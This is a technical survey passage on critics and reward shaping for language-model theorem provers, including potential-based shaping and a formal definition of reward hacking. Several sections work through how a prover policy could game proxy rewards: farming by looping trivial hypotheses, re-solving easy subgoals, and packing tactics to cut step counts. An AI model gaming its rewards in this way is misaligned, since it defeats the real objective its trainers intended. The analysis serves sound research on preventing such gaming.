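*LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that became unstable when its estimates were too favourable. A language model splits a theorem into subgoals, and the search tracks the estimated cost of finishing each one. The cost of a split is the sum of its subgoals' costs, and the cost of a goal is the lowest among its available splits. The search can always ask the model for a new split instead, and this option has an estimated cost too.

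A search can minimize the dollars spent on computing, but Jain and colleagues also tried to find proofs that stay within the subject of the theorem, by minimizing the number of library theorems cited from outside it. Since a proof may need none, they first estimated this count as 0 for every open goal. The estimate concerned proof quality, not provability, but it misled the search just as an overrated state would. A finished part of a proof that cited outside theorems had a count above 0, while an untried split was estimated at 0, so the search kept discarding finished parts and trying new splits, and the graph of goals grew enormously.

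In the older search algorithm AO\*, an estimate is safe if it never exceeds the work actually required, so 0 is always safe. But AO\* assumes that expanding a goal gives a fixed result. A language model can propose practically endless new ways to split a goal into subgoals, and with an estimate of 0 each one looks perfect until the prover has worked on it.

Jain and colleagues raised the starting estimate for the cost of a new split from 0 to 4, the 25th percentile of the costs in a set of practice problems. The search now replaces a split only if it costs more than 1.72 times the estimate for a new one. With an estimate of 0, the search would make another attempt at a goal whose finished proof cites 6 outside theorems. The new settings put the threshold at 6.9, so the search keeps that proof. Each result also updates the estimate for a new attempt at the same goal, so an estimate that is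 too low improves as results accumulate.

The estimates of how much computing each goal would need had a similar bias. A language model sorted goals into seven ranges of computing use. On practice problems, it picked the right range 34% of the time and came within one range 75% of the time. Its predictions were too low by a factor of 1.53 on average. Taking the lowest of several such estimates makes the bias worse, for the same reason that taking the highest of several noisy scores does. The safety margin for this objective is 1.85, the typical variation between two attempts at the same goal.

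In one Putnam problem, the model's first split left three subgoals estimated to cost $1.54 in total. The search rejected the split before working on any of them because the total exceeded $1.33, which is 1.85 times the $0.72 estimate for the whole theorem. The second split had an estimated cost of $0.91 and led to a proof. Jain and colleagues say that such cases are rare and that some replacement splits save nothing.

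LEVER solved 96.3% of 80 PutnamBench problems on a budget of $3 each, against 80.0% for an agent that works in one long conversation. Most of the savings came from working on each subgoal in a shorter conversation, so the result is little evidence of the quality of the estimates. If the agent reports that a subgoal is false, the search sets its cost to infinity without asking for a proof of the negation, so a mistaken report would permanently rule out a provable goal.

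### When the scores decide what the policy learns from

In expert iteration, the proofs a search finds become training data, so a critic that guides the search also influences the policy. InternLM2.5-StepProver began with a quick scan of its statements, limited to 10 rounds and 50 seconds each. Later scans allowed up to 2,000 rounds and an hour. After each scan, Wu and colleagues retrained the policy and the critic on the larger collection of proofs.

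The critic can teach the policy wasteful habits in this way, but not to reach unprovable states, because no finished proof passes through one. Suppose the critic overrates states with more hypotheses, so the search adds `k : n = n` to the running theorem before finishing with `nlinarith`. The kernel accepts the proof, and the policy learns to write the useless line. The critic's next training set then repeats its mistake by labeling the state with `k` as better than the state without it, since it comes later on a successful path. Wu and colleagues did find many irrelevant steps in their proofs, and they responded by continuing to search solved problems for shorter proofs.

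The critic also chose which half of the unproved statements got more search. Keeping the better half leads to less overrating than keeping only the single best. If all statements were equally hard and the critic's errors had a standard deviation of one unit, it would overrate the better half by 0.8 units on average and the best of 100 by 2.5.

A more serious problem is that both states in each of the critic's training pairs came from the same theorem, so its scores for different theorems may not be comparable. It may have learned to compare them anyway, because the opening state of one theorem can look like a late state in another. Wu and colleagues apparently did not run proof search on a sample of the rejected half, which would have shown how many provable statements the critic discarded.

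### What success in search leaves open about rewards

Best-first search uses only the order of the scores, while a reward based on changes in score also depends on their size. The gains from HunyuanProver's distance critic are therefore no evidence that its scores are the right size for rewards. MCTS adds a visit bonus to the score, so the size does matter there, and a good result with MCTS is slightly better evidence that the scores would work as rewards.

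Proof search also tests the critic only on states reached by a fixed policy's tactics. Suppose the critic overrates the states that follow a harmful `exfalso`, and the policy proposes that tactic once in 100 samples. With eight samples per state, the error would affect only about 8% of expansions. Training the policy on the critic's scores would make the tactic more common, so the critic would have to score many more of the states it misjudges.

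Many of the successful searches also had some protection against a bad critic. InternLM2.5-StepProver ran half of its passes without the critic, *Compile to Compress* picked attempts with some randomness, and *LeanProgress* gave its step counts a weight of only 0.2. The benchmarks count a theorem as solved if any attempt succeeds, so a critic that is misleading on a third of the theorems can still raise the total if the other passes solve those theorems. A policy trained on the critic's scores has no separate passes to make up for the critic's errors.

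A critic's failure in search is more informative than its success, because if it can't rank the better of two sibling states first, a reward based on its scores will often favour the wrong tactic. A critic with Bodla and Yang's critic-only results would be a poor starting point for reward training, although theirs rated plans rather than proof states.

A stricter search test requires no training. At each state, a tester could sample n tactics, keep the one the critic scores highest and never backtrack, as in QEDCartographer's test, then repeat the search with larger n. With a good critic, the search should finish more proofs as n grows. If the success rate peaks and then falls while the scores keep rising, the search is finding tactics that the critic overrates faster than it finds good ones, and training a policy on those scores would push it toward the same errors.

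## Turning the critic's scores into rewards

How much a critic's errors harm training depends on the rule that turns its scores into rewards. One rule can reward an overrated dead end more than a proof, while another leaves the ranking of policies unchanged given the same scores. Most of the theory below comes from general reinforcement learning. TacticZero, the only prover analyzed in detail here, trained on hand-set rewards rather than a learned critic's scores.

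### Three ways to pay

Suppose a theorem's proof takes three tactics and passes through two intermediate states, a and b. A different first tactic leads to x, a dead end that the critic overrates. The critic scores the start 0.3, a 0.2, b 0.6, and x 0.8. Every state below x is also a dead end and also scores 0.8. The reward for a finished proof is 1, with no discounting. The table compares an attempt that finishes the proof, an attempt that uses three tactics among x and the states below it, and the average over attempts that follow the correct path, of which 30% finish and the rest stop at b.

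| Reward | Finished proof through a and b | Three tactics among states like x | Correct path, finished 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished proof only | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Raw score of each new state | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Change in score, last score kept | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| Change in score, end set to zero | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

If the raw scores are used as rewards, the proof earns 0.2 + 0.6 + 1 = 1.8, while three visits to states like x earn 2.4. Over 50 tactics, the dead end would earn 40. A more accurate critic would not fix this. In a state correctly scored 0.9, the policy could earn another 0.9 for every tactic that led to an equally promising state, while finishing the proof would end the rewards.

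Subtracting 1 from every score penalizes delay, but it can also make failing early better than finishing a proof. The proof through a and b now gets a total reward of −0.8 − 0.4 + 1 = −0.2, so a policy does better by making an error that ends the attempt at once, if the error gets a reward of 0. More generally, Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding the same constant to every reward can change the best policy when episodes can end.

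If the reward is the change in the critic's score, the prover gains nothing by staying in the same proof state, provided that drops in score are penalized. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 example of what happens without such a penalty. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

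A Lean prover could do the same by repeatedly adding and clearing the useless hypothesis `k : n = n`. If the critic scores the state 0.05 higher with `k`, a reward that counts only score increases gives 0.05 per loop, so 20 loops give as much reward as a proof.

In the third row of the table, the reward counts both rises and falls in the score, but an attempt that runs out of budget keeps its last score. The attempt that visits x therefore earns 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. This is less than a path that always reaches a proof earns, but more than the average of 0.42 for a path that succeeds 30% of the time (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3). The correct path would have to succeed more than half the time to earn more than the dead end on average. In the last row, the score drops to 0 when the attempt ends, so the correct path earns more on average at any success rate above 0.

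### Why the differences cancel

The last row is an example of potential-based shaping. The theory calls the score of a state its potential, written Φ(s). For a tactic that leads from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount that training applies to later rewards. Over an attempt of three tactics, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

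The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the γ²Φ(s₂) terms cancel in the same way, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For an attempt of T tactics, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has potential 0, the sum is −Φ(s₀), whatever the policy did in between.

Every attempt at a theorem begins in the same state, so shaping subtracts the same number from every policy's expected reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In the table, each entry in the last row is 0.3 below the entry for finished proofs only. Shaping also leaves the best tactic in each state unchanged. If Q(s, t) is the expected reward after choosing tactic t in state s, shaping changes it to Q(s, t) − Φ(s), and Φ(s) doesn't depend on t.

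Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved a converse, that apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any other way of adding rewards to transitions can make a worse policy look best in some environment. Other forms are safe only with further assumptions about the environment.

Even a critic that scores states at random would leave the ranking of policies unchanged if used as the potential, although it might slow learning.

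### What the cancellation requires

**The score must be reset when an attempt ends.** Code that rewards each tactic with "score after minus score before" leaves out the final drop to 0 unless someone adds it. Müller and Kudenko state that the requirement also covers episodes that stop at a fixed length. A prover's attempt can also end through a timeout, a token limit or a fatal error, and each of these needs the same reset. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) uses this fix for exploration bonuses, leaving the potential unchanged until an episode's last step and then setting it to 0. Zero is a convention, and without discounting any fixed value would work if every failed attempt ended on it and a finished proof still earned more reward.

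**The shaping formula should use the same discount as training.** Suppose the critic predicts the number of remaining tactics, so Φ is −30 when 30 tactics remain, and the shaping formula uses γ = 0.99. A tactic that changes nothing then gets a reward of 0.99 × (−30) + 30 = 0.3. This is harmless if training discounts later rewards by the same factor. But if training adds up the rewards without a discount, 49 idle tactics get a total of 14.7, far more than the reward of 1 for a proof. For undiscounted training, γ should be 1 in the shaping formula.

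**The score must cover the whole state.** Some provers score each open goal separately. Suppose a goal scored 0.6 splits into two scored 0.7 and 0.9. If the state's potential is the product of the two, 0.63, the split earns 0.03, and shaping rewards for the rest of the proof bring the total to −0.6, as the theory requires. If each subgoal instead earns its own score minus its parent's, the split earns 0.1 + 0.3, but the total is −1.2 because the parent's score is subtracted twice. The policy would learn to avoid splits for no mathematical reason. A product of values between 0 and 1, like QEDCartographer's, would be a suitable potential.

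**The score should depend on the state, not on the tactic just chosen.** *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that if the potential also depends on the action, the term that shaping subtracts differs between actions and can change which one looks best. The agent must then add the potential back when it chooses an action, which is awkward for a language model because it samples tactics directly from its own probabilities. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes one group's method for converting any reward into a potential-based one, and a later paper that showed the conversion can change the best policy. That later paper proposed fading the extra reward out during training instead.

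A critic that reads the earlier tactics, as one version of *LeanProgress* does, is less of a problem. Its scores depend on the whole attempt so far, but the differences still cancel because every attempt begins with the same empty history.

**The starting score must be the same for every attempt at a theorem.** *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* notes that the step rewards along any single attempt equal the differences of some potential, but it does not claim that its Lean-based rewards preserve the best policy. A potential worked out backwards from each attempt's rewards can give the same theorem a different starting score each time, and then the starting score does not cancel when attempts are compared.

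### A critic that changes during training

Teams usually retrain the critic as the policy improves, so Φ changes. According to Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the cancellation survives if each reward uses the critic's current version at the moment of arrival for the new state and its version at the moment of departure for the old one:

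F = γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_old(s)

Devlin and Kudenko proved this in 2012. To see why the old score matters, suppose a proof attempt enters state x while the critic scores it 0.8. The team then replaces the critic with a better one that scores x and its successors 0.1. The attempt applies one more tactic, moving from x to one of those successors, and then ends.

| Tactic | Correct rule | New critic used for both scores |
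|---|---|---|
| start → x | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| x → another dead end | 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |
| end of attempt | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 |
| Total | −0.3 | 0.4 |

With the new critic in both places, the attempt keeps 0.7 in reward from the old critic's mistake. The simplest way to avoid this is to freeze one copy of the critic for each batch of attempts and use it to compute every reward in the batch.

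Old attempts cause a similar problem. Bahrpeyma warns against updating only one of the two scores in an old transition. Even if each attempt's rewards are consistent, comparing attempts scored by different critics can be unfair. If the old critic scored the start 0.3 and the new one scores it 0.5, a failed attempt totals −0.3 before the update and −0.5 after it. Recomputing all the rewards with a single critic removes the difference.

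Sources disagree about how much this guarantee covers. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that policy invariance holds even as the potential changes, so a team can keep improving the potential throughout training without biasing the policy. Bahrpeyma is more cautious. If the potential depends on the learner's own policy or past data, as a critic trained on the policy's attempts does, the result applies to a larger process that includes the learner, and he says nobody should claim invariance for the original problem. The disagreement matters less with a frozen critic, because the potential is fixed within each batch and the ordinary 1999 argument applies to the rewards the policy trains on in that batch.

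### What remains of the critic's help

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies, but the same property can remove the critic's influence entirely. Many language-model provers train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which makes several attempts at one theorem and gives each a credit equal to its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the basic version, every token of an attempt gets the same credit.

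Suppose one attempt in four succeeds. Without shaping, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25. With shaping, and with the critic's score set to zero at the end of each attempt, they are 0.7, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.3, which average −0.05. In both cases the successful attempt is 0.75 above average, the others are 0.25 below it, and the standard deviation is the same. So GRPO with whole-attempt credit trains the policy exactly as it would without the critic.

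If all four attempts fail, they all total −0.3 and the policy learns nothing, which is the sparse-reward problem again. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) makes the same point about goal-reaching tasks in general: setting the potential to zero at the end gives every finite episode that misses the goal the same return. Its method instead leaves the potential at its value when an episode ends, which gives up the guarantee but speeds up learning. For a prover, this would bring back the third row of the first table, and the failed attempt that ended at x would get the most credit of the four.

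The critic can still help if training credits each tactic separately. This table shows the shaped reward for each of the three tactics in each attempt, including the 1 for a finished proof.

| Attempt | First tactic | Second tactic | Third tactic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start → a → b → proof | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.7 |
| start → a → b, then failure | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| start → x, then two more tactics | +0.5 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

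If each tactic is credited only with its own reward, the tactic that leads to x gets +0.5 and the one that leads to a gets −0.1. Training then favours x, even though each attempt's total reward is correct. The −0.8 that cancels the critic's mistake goes to the last tactic of the attempt, when the prover had no good options left. Potential-based shaping therefore doesn't protect a policy from the critic's mistakes if the policy trains on one-step credit.

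One-step credit would work well with a perfect critic, but no perfect critic is available, and one-step credit passes the critic's errors straight to the policy. A perfect critic would score x at 0, so the first tactic towards x would get −0.3. Müller and Kudenko note that if the potential equals the best policy's true value, every optimal action earns a shaped reward of 0 and every other action earns less.

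Training algorithms can also use something in between. PPO (proximal policy optimization) computes a similar difference at each step from a learned value model, and credits each action with its own difference, plus λ times the next one, λ² times the one after, and so on. With λ = 0 this is one-step credit, and with λ = 1 the differences cancel again. In the example, the first tactic towards x gets 0.5 − 0.8λ², and the first tactic towards a gets −0.1 + 0.4λ − 0.3λ² on average if the path succeeds 30% of the time. The first tactic on the correct path, towards a, gets more credit only if λ is above about 0.77.

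The safe value of λ also depends on the length of the attempt. If the policy spends 50 tactics among states like x, the final −0.8 is multiplied by λ⁴⁹ before it reaches the first tactic. At λ = 0.95 that leaves only −0.06, so the tactic towards x gets about +0.44, while the tactic towards a still gets about 0.01. A λ that corrects the critic's error in three-tactic attempts can therefore fail in long ones, where teams most want intermediate rewards.

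Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a simple reinforcement learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial value estimates are higher by the potential Φ(s). The critic's score therefore acts as an initial estimate that experience can correct. The proof assumes a table of values and a fixed potential, so it is only an analogy for a neural prover.

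Even an ideal potential may not help if the learner's value estimates start at the wrong level. Müller and Kudenko tested one on a 25-by-25 grid. When all value estimates started at 1 or −1, the agent had not learned the route within 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but took longer to settle, and starting at 0.01 fixed that. Müller and Kudenko also derive limits on the potential for tasks that reward only reaching the goal. If the estimates start at 0, the potential should lie between the reward for failing and the reward for succeeding. A success probability between 0 and 1 fits this range when a proof earns a reward of 1.

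Using a remaining-step score as the potential can reward giving up. If the score is −30 when an attempt fails, the potential rises to 0, and one-step credit gives the last tactic a reward of +30. Converting the number of remaining steps d to 0.99ᵈ keeps the score between 0 and 1, so failure lowers the potential.

### TacticZero's rewards

Wu and colleagues' *TacticZero* gives a step reward of 0.1 for opening subgoals, 0.2 for solving one, and −0.1 otherwise. These rewards aren't potential-based, because opening a subgoal and then solving it returns the proof to where it was but still gives a total reward of 0.3. A failed attempt receives −5. A successful proof receives 5 if the agent had been proving that theorem at an above-average rate, and 15 if it had not.

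Wu and colleagues argue that the agent cannot farm rewards by repeating a tactic, because applying the same tactic to the same goal eventually changes nothing and earns −0.1. This holds for an agent that keeps working forwards. None of the agent's nine tactics can state an arbitrary new claim, as Lean's `have` does, so the supply of trivial subgoals should be limited.

But TacticZero can also return to any set of open goals it has already reached, because its state keeps them all. According to the paper, a tactic that has an effect always adds a new set of goals, apparently even if it repeats an earlier one. An agent could therefore split a goal into an easy part and a hard part, solve the easy part for a reward of 0.2, go back to before it was solved, and solve it again for another 0.2. The table shows what different behaviours would earn over the 50 tactics of a failed attempt, with and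 without the discount of 0.99 that Wu and colleagues used.

| Behaviour | Step rewards | Total after the −5 | Total with discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics with no effect | −5 | −10 | −7.0 |
| New subgoals with every tactic | 5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Opening a trivial subgoal and solving it, 25 times | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| One split, then solving the same easy part 49 times | 9.9 | 4.9 | 4.7 |

The −5 penalty makes farming less attractive but doesn't prevent it. Discounting weakens the penalty further, because the agent collects the small rewards early and receives the penalty at the end. Suppose the small rewards in an honest attempt cancel out, so it earns 5 or 15 for a proof and −5 for a failure. Without discounting, repeating the easy part would earn more than honest attempts at a 5-point theorem unless they succeed more than 99% of the time. For a 15-point theorem, honest attempts would have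 to succeed about half the time to match it.

There is no obvious sign that this happened. TacticZero proved 132 of 268 test theorems, while three established automatic provers together proved 112. Wu and colleagues trained it only on theorems known to be provable with its tactics, and when it failed on a theorem it had proved before, they guided it through an earlier proof. Both choices kept large rewards attainable, so training on harder theorems would have been a tougher test.

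A potential-based version would set the potential to −0.2 for each open goal. Opening a goal would lower the reward by 0.2, solving it would raise the reward by 0.2, and going back to an earlier set of goals would cancel any reward gained since. The potential would be 0 at the end of each attempt. The agent could no longer gain reward by repeating itself, but it would lose the bonus for opening subgoals, which Wu and colleagues included to encourage progress.

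More detailed hand-set rewards don't reliably help either, although the evidence is weak. *Granularity in Reward Shaping for Automated Theorem Proving Without Prior Knowledge* (Sena, 2025), a student project, found no consistent gain from them in a simulated Lean environment with two theorems.

### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of the risk. Let J₁(π) be the expected true reward of a policy π and J₂(π) its expected proxy reward, the one it trains on. The pair of rewards is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

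J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A true reward and its proxy are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that moving from π′ to π raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. For a prover, the true reward is 1 for a finished proof and 0 otherwise, and the proxy is that reward plus any reward from the critic.

Whether a pair is hackable depends on which policies are available. The table uses the running example, with the change in score as the reward and the last score kept.

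| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always finishes the proof | 1 | 0.7 |
| Always goes to x | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always stops at a | 0 | −0.1 |
| Finishes the proof half the time, otherwise stops at a | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If only the first three policies were available, the proxy and true rewards would be an unhackable pair, because they wouldn't rank any two of those policies in opposite orders. The proxy reward is higher for x than for a, but the true reward is the same for both. The fourth policy makes the pair hackable, because it proves the theorem half the time but gets less proxy reward than always going to x.

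Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Take two unhackable rewards, neither of which gives every policy the same value. Suppose first that the policy can choose one of several behaviours to follow at the start of an attempt.

1. Some policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Mixing them, by following the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise, gives every value in between.
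2. For any third policy, one mixture matches its true reward and one matches its proxy reward.
3. If these two mixtures had different values of λ, a mixture halfway between them would beat the third policy on one reward and lose to it on the other. The pair would then be hackable.
4. So the two values of λ are always the same, which means that both rewards rank all policies identically.

The same conclusion holds for policies that choose each action from the current state alone, though the proof is different. It also holds if only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies count. But for any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Training a language model changes its tactic probabilities by small amounts, so its policies are much closer to the first case than to a small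 fixed set.

Potential-based shaping ranks all policies exactly as rewarding only finished proofs would, provided the potential is set to zero wherever a proof attempt ends. By the 1999 converse result, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to do this without knowledge of the environment. If a critic's rewards change which of two policies earns more in total, training could move from the policy that is better at finishing proofs to the one that is worse.

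Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. One misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or training would never encounter that pair. They stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked, and suggest that later work could measure how likely training is to encounter a misranked pair. Their results also assume a finite environment, which is roughly true for a prover with limits on the length of states and attempts.

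Under this definition, no proxy can be hacked on a theorem that no available policy ever proves, because the true reward there is always 0 and no policy can do worse. But one policy trains on many theorems, and what it learns on some can change what it does on others. Suppose the last score is kept, failed attempts on unsolved theorems end at b and earn 0.3, and the policy proves its other theorems every time and earns 0.7. If it learned to move to states like x everywhere, it would gain 0.2 on each unsolved theorem and lose 0.2 on each solved one. Its average reward would rise whenever unsolved theorems outnumbered solved ones, even though it would stop proving anything. If the last score were set to 0 instead, the same change would gain nothing on the unsolved theorems and lose 1 on each solved one.

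## Training the prover and the critic together

Most teams go on training both models, so the output of each becomes training data for the other. One round goes like this:

1. The policy proposes tactics, and the critic's scores help decide which of the new states the search explores.
2. The search finishes some proofs, and the policy learns to imitate their tactics.
3. The critic learns from labels that the same searches produced.
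4. The next round starts with a policy that reaches different states and a critic that scores them differently.

All the provers below use the critic's scores to guide the search, not as rewards. The critic's errors therefore affect the policy by influencing which proofs it is trained to imitate.

The critic can be out of date, its training data can have gaps, or the policy can learn to lower the quantity the labels measure without getting better at proving theorems. These problems need different fixes. Retraining the critic more often keeps it current but does not fill the gaps in its data. Even an accurate, up-to-date critic can push the policy in the wrong direction if its labels measure a badly chosen quantity.

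### A critic that lags behind the policy

A critic trained on an older policy's attempts underrates states that the policy has since learned to finish. It overrates goals that the policy has become worse at proving. Its estimate for the state after `exfalso` doesn't go out of date, because no policy can finish the proof from there.

The states the policy reaches also shift. In *Compile to Compress*, Li and colleagues observed that the mix of failed proofs changes once the prover starts repairing its own attempts, because some kinds of failure appear only after an earlier repair.

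The prover and the critic can also come to depend on each other. The 2018 connection prover solved fewer problems when its critic was replaced with one from a run that had no learned policy. When Kaliszyk and colleagues instead replaced the final policy with the best one from the runs without a critic, the number of problems solved fell from 1,235 to 1,182. Either replacement may have been a weaker model, so these results don't show how much of each drop came from the mismatch.

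In *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, some machines search for proofs while others train the models, and the searching machines fetch new copies of the models every five minutes. In Equations, a simple environment the team built for proving mathematical identities, they compared this schedule with fetching copies every hour, every six hours or never. More frequent updates gave better results throughout training. But the policy and the critic share weights and are updated together, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from a fresher critic.

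Other teams retrain in slow rounds because each round needs so much computing. In the GPT-f experiments, described in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020), sampling proofs for the whole training set took about 20,000 GPU-hours per round. A model with 700 million parameters initially proved 42.6% of the evaluation theorems. After two rounds, it proved 43.2% when the team retrained only the policy on the new proofs, and 47.2% when the team also trained a critic. The comparison doesn't show whether the critic improved the training data or only the final search.

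### Learning only from what the search found

As training continues, more and more of the data comes from the prover's own searches. In the expert iteration that *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) describes, these searches had produced more than 90% of the data by the ninth round.

The critic's training labels can be misleading even when every proof is correct. The GPT-f team found that overfitting to the training theorems usually did not hurt results on new theorems, and sometimes improved them, but that it "dramatically" hurt the iterative training. A plausible reason is that a policy that has memorized proofs easily proves familiar theorems, so the critic learns that the states in those proofs are nearly always solvable and overrates similar states in new theorems.

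AlphaProof and Reap train their critics only on finished proofs, so the critics get no labels from theorems that the search fails to prove. The search uses its whole budget on those theorems and calls the critic most often there. In Reap, a single attempt at each of about 25,000 training theorems proved 19% of them before reinforcement learning and 45% after four stages of it. Even after the fourth stage, a single pass produced no labels for more than half of the theorems.

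HyperTree Proof Search also learns from unfinished goals. A solved goal gets the label 1. A goal gets 0 if every tactic the policy sampled for it fails or leads to a goal labelled 0. Any other goal that the search visited often is labelled with the average value of the tactic the search favoured there, which comes partly from the critic's own scores for states further down the tree.

Suppose the critic scores the state after `exfalso`, and every state below it, at 0.8. The search visits this branch 40 times without proving anything, while the policy keeps adding useless facts such as `k : n = n`, which Lean accepts. The state then gets a label of about 0.8, and the next critic learns the same error. Labeling every unproved goal 0 would correct this, but it would also train the critic to give low scores to provable goals when the search runs out of time on them.

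"HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving" tested both kinds of label and a search with no critic, which gave every open goal a value of 0.5. Metamath is a proof language whose only rule is substitution.

| Critic's label for unfinished goals | Metamath validation theorems | Metamath test theorems | Equations identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value from the search | 68.6% | 57.4% | 78.1% |
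| 0 | 67.6% | 57.4% | 63.1% |
| No critic | 64.8% | 52.2% | 65.6% |

On Equations, the critic trained on labels of 0 did worse than no critic, and the team concluded that these labels were too pessimistic. On Metamath, the two kinds of label gave almost the same results. So labels that depend on the critic's own scores were at least as useful for search, although the test didn't measure how often the critic kept overrating goals that nobody could prove.

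### A policy that fits the unit of measurement

Suppose the critic is up to date and accurate everywhere, and its labels count the tactics left in a proof. The policy can lower this count by finding a shorter argument or by putting more of the same argument into each tactic.

Tactic packing means combining several tactics into one step. For example, the earlier conjunction, `n ^ 2 > n ∧ n + 1 > n`, has a proof of three tactics and a one-line version, `constructor <;> nlinarith`, in which `<;>` runs the second tactic on every goal that the first one leaves. If the cost of a state is the length of its longest branch, packing lowers the cost from 2 to 1.

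If one packed line can finish the proof from a given state, a critic's estimate that the state is one step from the end is correct. The problem is that counting each line as one step treats a line that runs for ten seconds the same as one that runs for ten milliseconds.

If the underlying reward were −1 for every tactic, a proof that packs several steps into one tactic would earn more than the unpacked version. Potential-based shaping would not discourage this packing, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If the underlying reward were instead 1 for a finished proof and 0 otherwise, without discounting, the two proofs would earn the same total.

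### How Reap trains its two models

The clearest evidence about packing the policy and the critic into one network comes from Reap, in which Wang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model called Reaper-1. Its policy head writes tactics, and its value head predicts the remaining cost of the proof as a probability distribution over 32 bins. A separate model, which stays fixed during reinforcement learning, retrieves library theorems that might help.

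Reap counts each action as one step, where an action is the text that the policy submits to Lean at one time. An action can be a single tactic, several tactics joined by `<;>`, or a block of many lines. For a state with several independent goals, Reap counts only the actions needed to prove the hardest one, as AlphaProof does.

After supervised training on existing Lean proofs, the model went through five stages of reinforcement learning. In each stage, it searched for proofs with Monte Carlo tree search. The policy then learned to imitate the actions in the Lean-verified proofs, and the critic learned to predict the remaining cost at each state of those proofs. The search budget started at 512 simulations per attempt and doubled with each stage. The first four stages, RL1 to RL4, each went through the whole training set once.

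Progress had slowed by the fourth stage, so for RL5 the team raised the budget to 8,192 simulations, had the prover attempt each theorem eight times, and updated the models after each of 25 small batches, numbered B00 to B24. From B13 onwards, the team kept at most two successful proofs per theorem for training, choosing those with the lowest total cost.

Reap uses its critic to guide search, and from B13 it also uses the step count to select training data. The selection seems to rely on the verified proof's step count, taken from Lean's record of the actions, rather than on the critic's prediction.

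The search has two features that could favour packed actions. First, like AlphaProof's search, it lowers a state's score by about 1% for each action that the critic expects to remain. States with 3 and 4 expected actions remaining therefore score 0.970 and 0.961. This gap of about 0.01 is often larger than the exploration bonus. For example, under the settings for the miniF2F tests, a tactic with a sixth of the policy's weight and 20 of its state's 100 visits gets a bonus of about 0.003. So the predicted number of actions can determine where the search goes.

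Second, those settings divide each action's log-probability by 150 before the search uses it. If the policy gives a short tactic a log-probability of −3 and a long packed one −30, the packed action still gets 84% as much weight as the short one after the division. The policy is less likely to sample long actions, but the search hardly penalizes the length of those it does sample.

### What changed during training

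Wang and colleagues compared the models before reinforcement learning, after RL4 and after RL5, giving each one 32 attempts at the 244 miniF2F test theorems. Every row below except the first covers the 151 theorems that all three models solved, so a change in the mix of easy and hard theorems can't explain the differences.

| Measure | Before RL | After RL4 | After RL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all 244 theorems solved | 62.3% | 78.3% | 79.9% |
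| Mean actions per proof | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Median actions per proof | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean states in the search tree | 2,368 | 162 | 119 |
| Median characters per action | 19 | 23 | 66 |
| Tactic names per action | 1.38 | 1.38 | 2.80 |
| Actions that use `<;>` | 2.9% | 4.5% | 23.9% |

The fall from 21.7 actions to 5.2 has two parts with different causes. If the tactic names per action are an average over all the actions, multiplying them by the actions per proof gives the number of tactic names in a whole proof. That number is about 30 before reinforcement learning, 15.5 after RL4 and 14.6 after RL5. So the proofs really did get shorter up to RL4, by about half. Between RL4 and RL5, the number of actions halved again, but the number of tactics in the proof barely changed. (The count covers names in the text, so a tactic that `<;>` runs on five goals counts once, and the true amount of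 work in the RL5 proofs may be higher.)

The tactics that begin an action changed in the same way. Up to RL4, the share of actions that called an automated solver directly rose from 25.5% to 32.9%. In RL5 it fell to 22.2%, while the share that introduced an intermediate claim, such as with `have`, rose from 15.9% to 35.3%. The policy now called solvers inside those actions, and its use of `norm_num` rose from 23 times per 100 actions after RL4 to 48 after RL5.

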